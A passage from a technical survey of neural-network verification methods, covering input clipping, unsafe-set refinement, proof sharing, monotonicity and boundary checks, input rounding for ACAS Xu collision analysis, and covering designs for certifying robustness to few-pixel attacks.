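With one constraint, this gives the exact minimum of the linear bound over the unproved part. With several constraints, each has its own β, and the verifier adjusts the β values one at a time. It may miss the best combination, but the bound holds for any non-negative values. On one hard ACAS Xu problem, a round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten steps, took 2.47 seconds and had about the same average error.

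### How much work clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks where input splitting is the usual approach. Lsnc concerns controllers with Lyapunov functions, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks inside computer systems. The table gives the total subproblems, in millions, and the total time for the proved properties. The last row combines relaxed and complete clipping.

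| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 (115 s) | 7.15 (281 s) | 4.44 (1,581 s) |
| Relaxed, before the split | 92.4 (99 s) | 3.12 (151 s) | 2.69 (1,194 s) |
| Relaxed, after the split | 66.4 (98 s) | 2.56 (150 s) | 2.30 (1,166 s) |
| Complete | 5.3 (84 s) | 1.53 (169 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% on lsnc, 79% on ACAS Xu and 52% on nn4sys, but each remaining subproblem took longer. On lsnc, it took about 11 times as long per subproblem as relaxed clipping after the split but needed one-twelfth as many subproblems, so it was slightly faster overall. On nn4sys, it took 2.6 times as long per subproblem and removed only 7% more of them. Relaxed clipping was the better choice there and, by a small margin, on ACAS Xu.

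The ACAS Xu times probably overstate the benefit of clipping. Zhou and colleagues label the unclipped row as a result from the 2024 competition, but their problem-by-problem times for the unclipped verifier add up to about 160 seconds, not 281. Most of the benefit came from two hard problems. One took 19.2 seconds without clipping and 3.6 with complete clipping, and its subproblems fell from 5.5 million to 112,000. The other timed out without clipping but took 6.9 seconds with it, which raised the number of proofs from 138 to 139. On the easier problems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

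The gains were larger on three control tasks, each with a three-day time limit. One controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the other two steer a drone in a vertical plane. The states to check form a thin shell inside a large box. For the cart and the first drone task, they are the states where the Lyapunov function is between 0.2 and 0.20001.

| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
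|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Drone | over 3 days | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
| Drone, larger region | over 3 days | over 3 days | 104,614 s |

Zhou and colleagues write in the paper that the verifiers could not solve any of the three tasks without clipping, but they report in their talk slides that the verifier solved the cart task in 27 minutes without it. For the larger drone region, the verifier found a proof in 29 hours with complete clipping and had found none after three days without it. Even with complete clipping, the smaller drone task took 1.1 billion subproblems.

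Clipping also works with neuron splitting. If a subproblem fixes a neuron as active, any counterexample in it must lie where the upper linear bound on that neuron's z is at least 0, which is again a linear constraint on the inputs. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Complete clipping worked best when applied only to selected neurons. On TinyImageNet, clipping the 20 most promising neurons per layer took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 22.7 when clipping all of them.

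### Carrying the unsafe outputs back to the inputs

In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) start from the set of unsafe outputs and work out which inputs could reach it. They represent a region as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1. The computed output region uses the same weights as the input region, plus any added to account for errors in approximating the activation functions. A condition on the output therefore translates directly into a condition on the input.

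In one example, the first output is y₁ = 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂, where the weights β₁ and β₂ also determine the input, and the output is unsafe if y₁ ≥ 1.5. An unsafe output therefore requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which leaves a triangle covering an eighth of the square of possible weights. If the formula for y₁ also contained an error term of up to 0.25, the verifier would have to assume the worst case and could conclude only that an unsafe output requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 0.5.

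Every unsafe input stays in the reduced region, so the network is safe on the original region exactly when it is safe on the reduced one. But the reduced region doesn't produce all the outputs of the original, so the method suits proving a property but not computing the network's full output range.

In practice the method is very close to relaxed clipping. To save memory and avoid linear programs, Koller and colleagues store only limits on the weights, which they compute with the same formula as relaxed clipping. In the example, they would keep a quarter of the square. The main difference is that they run eight rounds of bounding and shrinking after every split. In their test on 45 ACAS Xu problems, using exact limits took 823 seconds per problem instead of 1.0 and reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0.

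They compared their verifier with and without the refinement, averaging over problems that it solved both ways:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without | Subproblems with | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp (sentence classification) | 4,401.8 | 1,529.2 | 1.6 s | 0.3 s |
| dist-shift (distribution shift) | 64.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 1,611.2 | 651.5 | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
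| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 38.0 | 31.5 | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 117.6 | 110.8 | 18.7 s | 36.1 s |

The refinement reduced the number of subproblems on all eight benchmarks in the study but slowed the verifier down on ACAS Xu, linearizenn and tllverifybench, which have five, four and two inputs respectively. Plain input splitting was already fast on ACAS Xu and linearizenn, and there was little to remove on tllverifybench. The refinement still helped on hard problems, though average times obscure this. It cut the longest run on ACAS Xu from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds and raised the number of problems solved on safenlp from 873 to 963.

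### Bounding the preimage

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. Both clipping and unsafe-set refinement compute an outer approximation of the preimage of the unsafe outputs, which contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. If this approximation is empty, the property is proved. An inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, so if the chosen outputs are the required ones, every input in it is proved to satisfy the property.

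*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both kinds for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. Its contraction step works backwards through the layers. Suppose s₁ and s₂, the values from the last hidden layer, lie between 0 and 1, and an output is unsafe when 2s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1. For an unsafe output, s₁ can then be at most 0.5. If s₁ = z² for a z between 0 and 1, then z can be at most about 0.71. This limit on z restricts the values in the layer before, and so on back to the inputs.

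For a linear step, the program does the same calculation as relaxed clipping, but with the network's exact weights. To invert an activation function, it repeatedly halves an interval and takes its outer end as the limit, so that the limit is never too tight. This works only if the function always rises or always falls over the current range; otherwise, the program leaves the range of z unchanged. Finally, it clips the input box with a linear bound on the whole network, as Zhou and colleagues do.

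Albool and Shoukry prove that the contraction never removes an input that reaches the chosen outputs. If any interval becomes empty, that part of the region contains no such input, so the program discards that part. Otherwise it can compute new bounds on the smaller region and contract again. Describing a whole preimage is a larger task than verification, which only has to establish whether any unsafe input exists. BernBRS is designed to describe as much of the input region as possible, so it works on the parts with the largest estimated volume first.

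### Reusing a proof for another region

Proof sharing uses a proof about one input region to skip part of the work on another. Suppose a verifier has proved that the final output satisfies the property whenever the values at layer 3 lie in a box T. If the bounds it computes at layer 3 for a new region lie inside T, the property holds for that region too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The two input regions don't have to overlap. The result is sound as long as the property and the layers after layer 3 are the same.

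The set T is called a template. To build one, earlier methods found the largest ball around an image that the verifier could prove safe, took its bounds at the chosen layer, and widened them as long as the rest of the proof still worked. This can help when one image has many similar regions to verify, such as one for each position of a small patch that an attacker might alter.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, model the speed-up as follows. If a fraction ρ of the regions match a template at layer k of L equally costly layers, and building and comparing templates adds a fraction q to the running time, then

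speed-up = 1 / (1 + q − ρ(L − k)/L)

In a seven-layer network, a template at layer 3 that matches 60% of regions saves 34% of the verification work. If checking for matches adds 10% to the original work (q = 10%), the verifier runs 1.32 times as fast as it would without templates. If no regions match, it runs at 0.91 times its normal speed.

A template has to be wide enough to contain many regions but narrow enough for the rest of the proof to succeed. A neuron that is unstable for one region is also unstable in any template that contains that region. When different regions have different unstable neurons, a template that covers them all has many unstable neurons, and its bounds are likely to be too loose. Das and colleagues therefore measured what share of a layer's neurons were stable in most of the regions.

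In most networks this share dropped quickly in the first layer, where few regions matched a template. Later layers had more matches, but matching there saves less work. Training made a large difference, and networks trained to be provably robust generally had more matches. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had high shared stability in early layers but few matches, because the limits on individual neurons differed too much.

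Das and colleagues built a tool called FastCert that first tries one, two or four templates at each layer on 200 sample regions. It uses templates only at layers where the estimated match rate is high enough to save time. They compared it with an earlier fixed rule of one template at layers 2 and 3, using 75,000 regions around each of ten images. These are some of the results, with speed-ups relative to using no templates:

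| Network | Fixed rule: matches | Fixed rule: speed-up | FastCert: matches | FastCert: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained for provable robustness | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, trained on attacks | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photos, trained for provable robustness | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| Photos, standard training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

In the second row, the match rate is high but the gain is small, which the formula would explain if most matches came at late layers. FastCert was faster than the fixed rule in 46 of 48 comparisons, with an average speedup of 1.13 times. Where templates didn't help, the fixed rule slowed verification by about 10% on average and FastCert by 1.6%. All these tests used incomplete verifiers and shared proofs only between regions around the same image.

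## Checking only the boundary or the corners of the region

Input splitting and clipping both account for every input in the region. For some networks, the verifier can decide whether a property holds throughout the region by checking only two corners, or only the outer surface. This works only if the network meets a side condition. The absolute-value network from the first section is a counterexample. It outputs 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but 0 at x = 0, so the property that the output is at least 0.5 holds at both ends and fails at x = 0.

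### Monotone networks

A network f is monotone if its output never falls when any of its inputs rise. Let l be the corner of a box where every input is at its lower limit, and u the corner where every input is at its upper limit. Any input x in the box lies between l and u in each dimension, so f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). Since l and u are themselves in the box, f(l) and f(u) are the exact minimum and maximum. The verifier therefore needs only two runs of the network, regardless of the number of inputs. If the output always falls as one input rises, the verifier swaps that input's lower and upper limits when it forms the two corners.

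A network may be monotone in only some of its inputs. If the property is g > 0 and g never decreases as x₁ increases, the verifier can fix x₁ at its lower limit and check a box with one fewer dimension. ReluVal checks for monotonicity as it splits the region. This check reduced its average running time by 16.91% in the tests reported in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*.

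The quantity that the property constrains must be monotone. A two-corner proof that y₁ ≥ y₂ therefore requires y₁ − y₂ to be monotone, because this difference can rise and fall even when both outputs rise with every input.

### Monotonicity by design

A network is guaranteed to be monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Raising an input then never lowers any value in the network. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, get non-negative weights by training unconstrained weights and using their absolute values. On such a network, interval bound propagation gives the same output bounds as evaluating the two corners, because the lower end of each interval depends only on the lower ends in the layer before. In their tests, checking the corners was 10 to 11 times faster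 than interval bound propagation.

A monotone network can't represent an output that rises and then falls. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore build a network as the difference of two monotone ones, f = p − q. Its output on a box is at least p(l) − q(u) and at most p(u) − q(l). These bounds are sound but usually not exact, because p and q may not reach their opposite extremes at the same input.

For example, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| takes values from 0 to 1 on [0, 2]. If p(x) = x and q(x) = 2ReLU(x − 1), the limits are −2 and 2. If p(x) = min(x, 1) and q(x) = ReLU(x − 1), the limits are −1 and 1, a width of 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the total amount by which f rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. Here f rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so no other choice of p and q can give a narrower range.

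They add this width to the quantity that training minimises. On an eight-layer network with one input, the resulting limits were 1.05 times as wide as the range found by sampling. α-CROWN, which tunes linear bounds, produced limits 1.002 times as wide but took 20,600 times as long. The design suits deep networks better than shallow ones. In a separate comparison with two-layer networks, its limits were 5.92 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes. It also doesn't help with networks that have already been trained in the usual way. For those, *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) computes interval limits from bounds on the slopes of the activation functions, but these limits can also be wider than the true range.

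### Proving monotonicity from gradient bounds

A network with weights of both signs can still be monotone on a particular box. To prove it, the verifier bounds the rate at which the output changes with each input. If none of these rates can be negative anywhere in the box, the network is monotone there.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) increases with both inputs when x₁ is in [1, 2] and x₂ is in [0, 2], so two corners give its exact range. The first neuron is always active. The second is unstable, so its slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. The output changes at a rate of 3 − s with x₁ and 3 + s with x₂, and both rates are at least 2. The minimum is therefore 2, at (1, 0), and the maximum is 12, at (2, 2). Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of 1, and linear bounds give about 1.67. If both inputs ranged from −1 to 1, the first neuron would be unstable too,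 and the rate for x₁ could be as low as −1. The verifier would then have to split the box and try again.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) extends this calculation to deep ReLU networks. The method passes bounds backwards through the chain rule, and the resulting bounds on each rate of change are guaranteed but may be loose. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead frames the search for a monotonicity violation as an optimisation problem with a binary variable for each ReLU. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that visits every linear piece of the network inside the region and compares the signs of its coefficients, which also shows where monotonicity fails. These exact searches can be as hard as the original verification problem, so they are most useful when one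 proof of monotonicity can be reused for many properties or boxes.

A verifier can also use monotonicity for a single neuron. Albool and Shoukry describe each polynomial activation function on an interval by its Bernstein coefficients. If no coefficient is smaller than the one before it, the function never decreases on that interval, so its values at the two endpoints give its exact range. Some monotone functions fail this test.

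### Why a safe boundary can be enough

Many networks are not monotone on the region of interest, but a weaker condition can still allow the verifier to skip the interior. In *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) consider properties of the form "every output lies in a safe set S". They start with networks that are homeomorphisms, meaning they are continuous, never send two inputs to the same output, and have a continuous inverse. Such a network must have as many outputs as inputs. It sends the boundary of the input region to the boundary of the output set and the interior to the interior.

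Suppose S is convex and the whole boundary of the input region maps into S, but some interior input maps to a point y outside S. Because S is convex, some ray from y never touches S. The output set is bounded, so the ray must leave it at a boundary point outside S. But every boundary point of the output set comes from the boundary of the input region, which maps into S. This is a contradiction, so y cannot exist.

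The idea comes from work on differential equations. *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets* explains that if an equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, the map from starting states to later states is a homeomorphism. This applies to neural ODEs, in which a network gives the rate of change of a state and the output is the state after a fixed time. Running the equation backwards from the output recovers the input.

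A box with n inputs has 2n faces, and on each face one input stays at its lower or upper limit. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs for each face and reports the property as proved if all these bounds lie in S. If not, it can cut the faces into smaller pieces and try again.

### Testing the condition

For other networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, Liang and colleagues use the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. If the Jacobian's determinant is never zero in the region, the network is invertible near every point there. For two inputs and two outputs with rates a, b, c and d, the determinant is ad − bc. If a and d lie in [1, 2], and b and c lie in [−0.5, 0.5], then ad is at least 1 and bc is at most 0.25, so the determinant is at least 0.75 and the test succeeds.

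Liang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a network that passes is a homeomorphism on the region. A map can be invertible near every point and still send different inputs to the same output, as when a strip is wound more than once around a ring. The boundary check is still sound, because the argument above requires only that no interior input maps to the boundary of the output set, and invertibility near each point ensures this.

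In a longer version, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, use this weaker requirement directly. An open map sends every open set to an open set, so an interior input always lands in the interior of the output set. Some boundary inputs may land there too, which does no harm. They prove that a network is an open map if three things are true:

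- no layer is wider than the one before it
- every weight matrix has full rank
- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, as sigmoid and tanh are

The number of outputs can now be smaller than the number of inputs, and checking the rank of a matrix takes much less computation than bounding a determinant over a whole region. If only the later layers satisfy the conditions, the verifier can compute a box containing the values that enter them and check the faces of that box. In one small example, the network widens from two inputs to four neurons, then narrows to three neurons and two outputs. Checking the eight faces of the four-dimensional box gave ranges for the two outputs that were 5% and 10% narrower than those from interval bound propagation.

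### Removing only part of the interior

When the Jacobian test fails on the whole region, it may succeed on smaller parts. The verifier splits the region into boxes, tests each one, and removes those that pass, except any that touch the region's boundary. If the outputs from all the remaining boxes are safe, the original claim holds. Unlike clipping, this method removes inputs whose outputs the verifier has never bounded, and the proof depends on the safe boxes that surround them.

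Liang and colleagues tried this on a network with two inputs, seven tanh neurons and two outputs. They cut the region into 40,000 boxes, and 31,473 passed the test. Of these, 544 touched the boundary and had to stay, so the verifier had to bound the outputs of 9,071 boxes. But it still had to run the Jacobian test on all 40,000, so the total work fell by much less than the number of boxes did. They give times for another network, where the remaining part made up 54% of the region. The test took 10.4 seconds and the bounding took 25.2, for a total 25% below the 47.3 seconds needed to bound the whole region.

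### Measured savings on whole regions

Liang and colleagues report their largest saving on a network with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs. With interval arithmetic, the verifier needed 10,000 boxes to prove the property over the whole unit square, but only 400 pieces when it checked just the boundary. The count of 400 excludes the Jacobian test, which has to cover the whole square.

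They also timed the method on larger networks, cutting the region or its boundary more finely until the proof succeeded. These are the results of the final, successful rounds:

| Network | Whole region | Boundary only |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral neural ODE, 2 inputs | 49 boxes, 671 s | 16 pieces, 221 s |
| Sigmoid network, 2 inputs | 64 boxes, 95.5 s | 20 pieces, 28.5 s |
| Sigmoid network, 3 inputs | 8 boxes, 5.9 s | 6 pieces, 4.4 s |

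The times for the sigmoid networks appear to leave out the Jacobian test, which the neural ODE doesn't need. For the neural ODE, which has 12 inputs, bounding the whole region in one pass failed, but checking the region's 24 faces succeeded in about two hours. Splitting each input's range in two would have produced 4,096 boxes.

For open maps, they compared the widths of the output limits on networks with random weights and up to 80 inputs. In the text, they report an improvement of 25% to 40% over DeepZ, a zonotope method, but their tables show average reductions of only 2% to 23%. On the two networks with 80 inputs, the limits were 2% to 6% narrower, and the verifier had to bound 160 faces to get them.

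### Safe sets with holes

The argument for checking the boundary fails if the safe set S has a hole. Suppose the network returns its input unchanged, the region is a disc of radius 1, and S is the ring of points between 0.5 and 1.5 from the centre. The edge of the disc lies inside the ring, so the boundary check succeeds, but the centre of the disc is unsafe. Safe sets have holes when, for example, a vehicle has to avoid an obstacle, because the safe positions are all those outside the obstacle.

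Liang and colleagues require S to be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out the ring, but it is not enough when the network has three or more outputs. A hollow ball is simply connected, because any loop in it can shrink by sliding around the cavity. The same counterexample therefore works with a hollow ball as S and a solid ball as the region. The requirement should instead be that every unsafe point can be moved to infinity without passing through S. Convex sets satisfy this, including the boxes in their experiments.

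### ReLU networks

The theorems don't cover ReLU networks. ReLU maps all negative numbers to the same point, so it is neither strictly increasing nor an open map. It also has no derivative at 0, and the Jacobian test requires one there.

Checking the boundary is still enough for a ReLU network if no layer is wider than the one before and S is closed and convex. Giving ReLU a small positive slope for negative inputs and slightly changing the weights produces a network that meets the open-map conditions, with outputs as close to the original's as desired. If the original had a safe boundary and an unsafe interior output, a close enough copy would map the boundary into a slightly enlarged S and some interior point outside it, which the theorem rules out. This argument doesn't cover networks that widen, such as the absolute-value network (one input to two neurons) or the ACAS Xu networks (5 inputs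 to 50 neurons).

### Many inputs

The advantage of checking only the boundary disappears as the number of inputs grows. If the verifier cuts each of n inputs into k parts, the whole region contains kⁿ boxes and the boundary has 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ pieces. The boundary has fewer pieces only if k is greater than 2n. With two inputs and k = 100, there are 400 pieces and 10,000 boxes, as in the example above. With five inputs and k = 10, both counts are 100,000. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 1,568 faces, each with 783 free pixels, so the verifier would have to cut every pixel's range into more than 1,568 parts for the boundary to have fewer pieces. Without any cuts, it would have to solve 1,568 problems that are almost as large as the original.

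Checking the boundary can take longer than checking the whole region, even with few inputs. In a later paper, *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) ran the reachability program CORA on the whole region and on the boundary alone, without splitting either further. On a spiral system with two inputs, the boundary gave tighter bounds (1.15 on their measure, compared with 1.61) but took 3.6 times as long. On a system with five inputs, it took 8.3 times as long for a smaller improvement. With their own faster interval method, checking the boundary on the five-input system took 8.5 times as long and didn't tighten the bounds. Their later verifier, described in *TNODEV* (2026), splits the whole input region instead.

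## Finite input sets: rounding to a grid and covering few-pixel changes

If an input region contained only finitely many inputs, a verifier could run the network on each one instead of computing bounds. Rounding every input to a grid makes the region finite, but the proof then holds only for a network that rounds its inputs. For attacks that change a few pixels of an image, there are finitely many possible sets of changed pixels. A verifier can check these sets in large groups and still prove the original claim.

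### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding layer in front of networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. For an evenly spaced grid with step s that includes the value b, the layer replaces an input x with

q(x) = round((x − b)/s) · s + b

On an uneven grid, q rounds each input value to the nearest grid value. The combined network computes f(q(x)), so f receives only grid points. It therefore satisfies a property on a region X exactly when f satisfies that property at every point of q(X), the set of grid points to which the inputs in X round. Running f on all these points is a sound and complete way to verify the combined network on X.

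ACAS Xu suits this method because its networks replaced a lookup table, which has entries only at grid points. Jia and Rinard used a grid based on a public version of the system, with 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 speeds for each aircraft. That makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The rounding layer leaves these points unchanged, so they could train the networks on the table as usual and add the layer afterwards.

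They trained their own networks because the developers of ACAS Xu could not release the original training data. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 neurons and the large one has seven of 100. The test was property 9, which many verifiers find the slowest. It requires a strong left turn when an intruder is near, even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn. ReluVal, which splits the input region, used several processor cores, and the grid checks used one:

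| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, without rounding | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| 60 grid points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

One pass over the full grid produces the outputs needed to check any number of properties, and each property adds only the time to compare those outputs with it. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while the full grid check took 2.3 times as long.

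The 60 points are those inside the limits of property 9, which is slightly too few. The property covers angles to the intruder down to −0.4 radians, and the nearest grid values are about −0.314 and −0.471. Since −0.4 is closer to −0.471, some inputs in the region round to a point outside it. Jia and Rinard's definition of q(X) includes such points, which would raise the count to at least 90. The proof is incomplete without them, but checking them would take almost no extra time.

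### What the proof covers

The proof covers f(q(x)), so the aircraft must run the network with its rounding layer. Without that layer, the network could receive unchecked inputs between the grid points, however fine the grid. For example, if a layer rounds every input in [−1, 1] to −1 or 1, the absolute-value network always outputs 1, which satisfies the property that the output is at least 0.5. Without the layer, the network outputs 0 at x = 0 and violates the property.

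The rounding layer added about 2% to the running time. The small network chose the same advisory as the lookup table at 96.87% of the grid points, and the large one at 98.54%. Rounding has no effect at grid points, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy the system loses between them. To assess that loss, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

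The method works for any type of network, because it only requires running the network. It can also run the same software as the aircraft, which avoids differences in arithmetic between the verifier and the deployed program. But it is practical only for networks with few inputs, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of boxes does in input splitting.

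### Rounding a whole control loop

Property 9 concerns a single advisory, but the advisory can change every second while both aircraft keep moving, so a network that satisfies the property could still steer two aircraft into each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the original networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

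The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the system's own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It ends in a collision if the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet when the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation is zero.

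Bak and Tran round the state of the encounter, which consists of the aircraft's relative position, the own aircraft's heading and both speeds. They calculate the distance and angles that the networks need from the rounded state. The motion during one second of a fixed turn is a linear map in these coordinates, so they can also run it backwards exactly. Their search starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 starting cases, which include the five possible last advisories and two cases for vertical motion.
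2. For one case, compute the set of states from which the last advisory leads to this collision one second later.
3. Find every grid cell that this earlier set touches, and run the network on its rounded state. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so try all five. Discard each combination for which the network gives a different advisory from the one in step 2.
4. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet away, report a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from each remaining cell. If no cells remain, this collision cannot happen.

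The search is sound for the rounded system. Every path to a collision ends in one of the starting cases. One second earlier, the path is in a cell where the network gives the required advisory, so step 3 keeps that cell. The same holds for every second before it. In theory the search could go back forever without reaching a valid start, but this never happened.

### The collisions

The search found collisions in the rounded system, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states of those collisions without rounding and found collisions in the original system too. If a replay didn't end in a collision, they could halve the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

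In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path and causes a collision.

A third case lasts 159 seconds and has a slow intruder, flying at 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, although both values describe the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

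Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million starting cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, the search again found a collision in the original system. The safety proof does not extend to the original system, but a collision found in the rounded system disproves the original's safety if it also occurs in the replay. The analysis checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks.

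Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in level flight, and each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions. The highest ownship speed in any of these collisions was 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found a level-flight collision at 881.6 feet per second. When the vertical separation was also changing, a batch contained only 0.07 collisions on average.

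An earlier study proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a simpler version of the system with smaller networks and fixed speeds. The study computed bounds on the networks' outputs for 74 million parts of the input space, which took 227 processor hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's search covered the larger ACAS Xu networks in 60.6 seconds, or at most about two processor hours on their server. Again, this result applies only to the rounded system.

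### Changing any few pixels

In a few-pixel attack, an attacker may change only t pixels of an image, but can choose any t pixels and set them to any allowed brightness. The property to verify is that the network's classification stays the same. The input region is not a box, because the attacker chooses which pixels to change. The smallest box that contains it is the set of all possible images, and no useful classifier gives them all the same classification.

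If the t pixels that may change are fixed, the region is a box with t free dimensions. The whole region is the union of these boxes over all sets of t pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 / 120 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. Checking all of them at a million per second would take 28 days for a single image.

A covering design reduces this number. It is a collection of larger pixel sets of equal size, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, an image with seven pixels has 21 pairs of pixels, and these seven blocks cover them all:

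{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Suppose the verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same whatever values the three pixels in a block take. This proof also covers every change to only two of them, since the third can keep its original value. Seven such proofs, one for each block, therefore cover all 21 pairs of pixels.

This reduction preserves the original claim about the original network. Every image the attacker could produce lies in at least one of the boxes that the verifier proves, including images with brightness values between grid points. Only the list of pixel sets is finite. The blocks must cover every set of t pixels, and whether they do depends only on the list of blocks, not on the network.

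The number of blocks can still be large. A block of 80 pixels contains 80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 / 120 = 24,040,016 sets of five, so covering all 2.4 × 10¹² sets would take at least 101,372 blocks, even if no two blocks shared a set. Bigger blocks would reduce the count, but the verifier would have to let more pixels change at once, so its bounds would more often be too loose.

### CalZone and CoVerD

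Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built the verifier CalZone on this idea and presented it in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* at the programming conference SPLASH (2023). CalZone computes bounds for each block with a fast, incomplete verifier. If this doesn't verify a block, CalZone covers the block with smaller ones and tries again, which is branch and bound on sets of pixels. If a block with only t pixels still fails, CalZone sends it to a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which treats the two states of each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice and gives an exact answer.

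If the block size is reduced only slightly, most of the smaller blocks may fail too, but if it is reduced a lot, there are too many of them. CalZone therefore first tests random blocks of each size to measure how often they succeed and how long they take, then calculates which sequence of sizes should take the least time.

Its successor, CoVerD (*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, 2024), allows blocks of different sizes in the first covering. Deleting pixels from a larger covering can produce such a covering. Deleting pixel 7 from the example leaves four blocks of three pixels and three blocks of two, which still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD predicts how many blocks of each size several candidate coverings contain, and chooses the covering with the lowest estimated running time.

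### Counting the changes inside a block

CalZone and CoVerD allow every pixel in a block to change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) enforces this limit within each block. To find the smallest value of a linear function of the pixels, the verifier calculates, for each pixel, the largest decrease that changing it alone could cause. It then subtracts only the t largest decreases from the function's value at the original image, whereas over a box, where every pixel in the block can change, it would subtract all of them.

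The function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ has the value 3.95 at the original input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and each input can range from −1 to 1. Changing only y₁, y₂ or y₃ can lower the value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. If all three can change, the minimum is −12. If only two can, it is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example network, this improvement raises the lower limit on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is never negative.

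The result is exact for a linear function, even though the region is not convex, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the region's convex hull is the intersection of the full box with the set of points where the inputs' changes, each divided by the largest change possible in its direction, add up to at most t.

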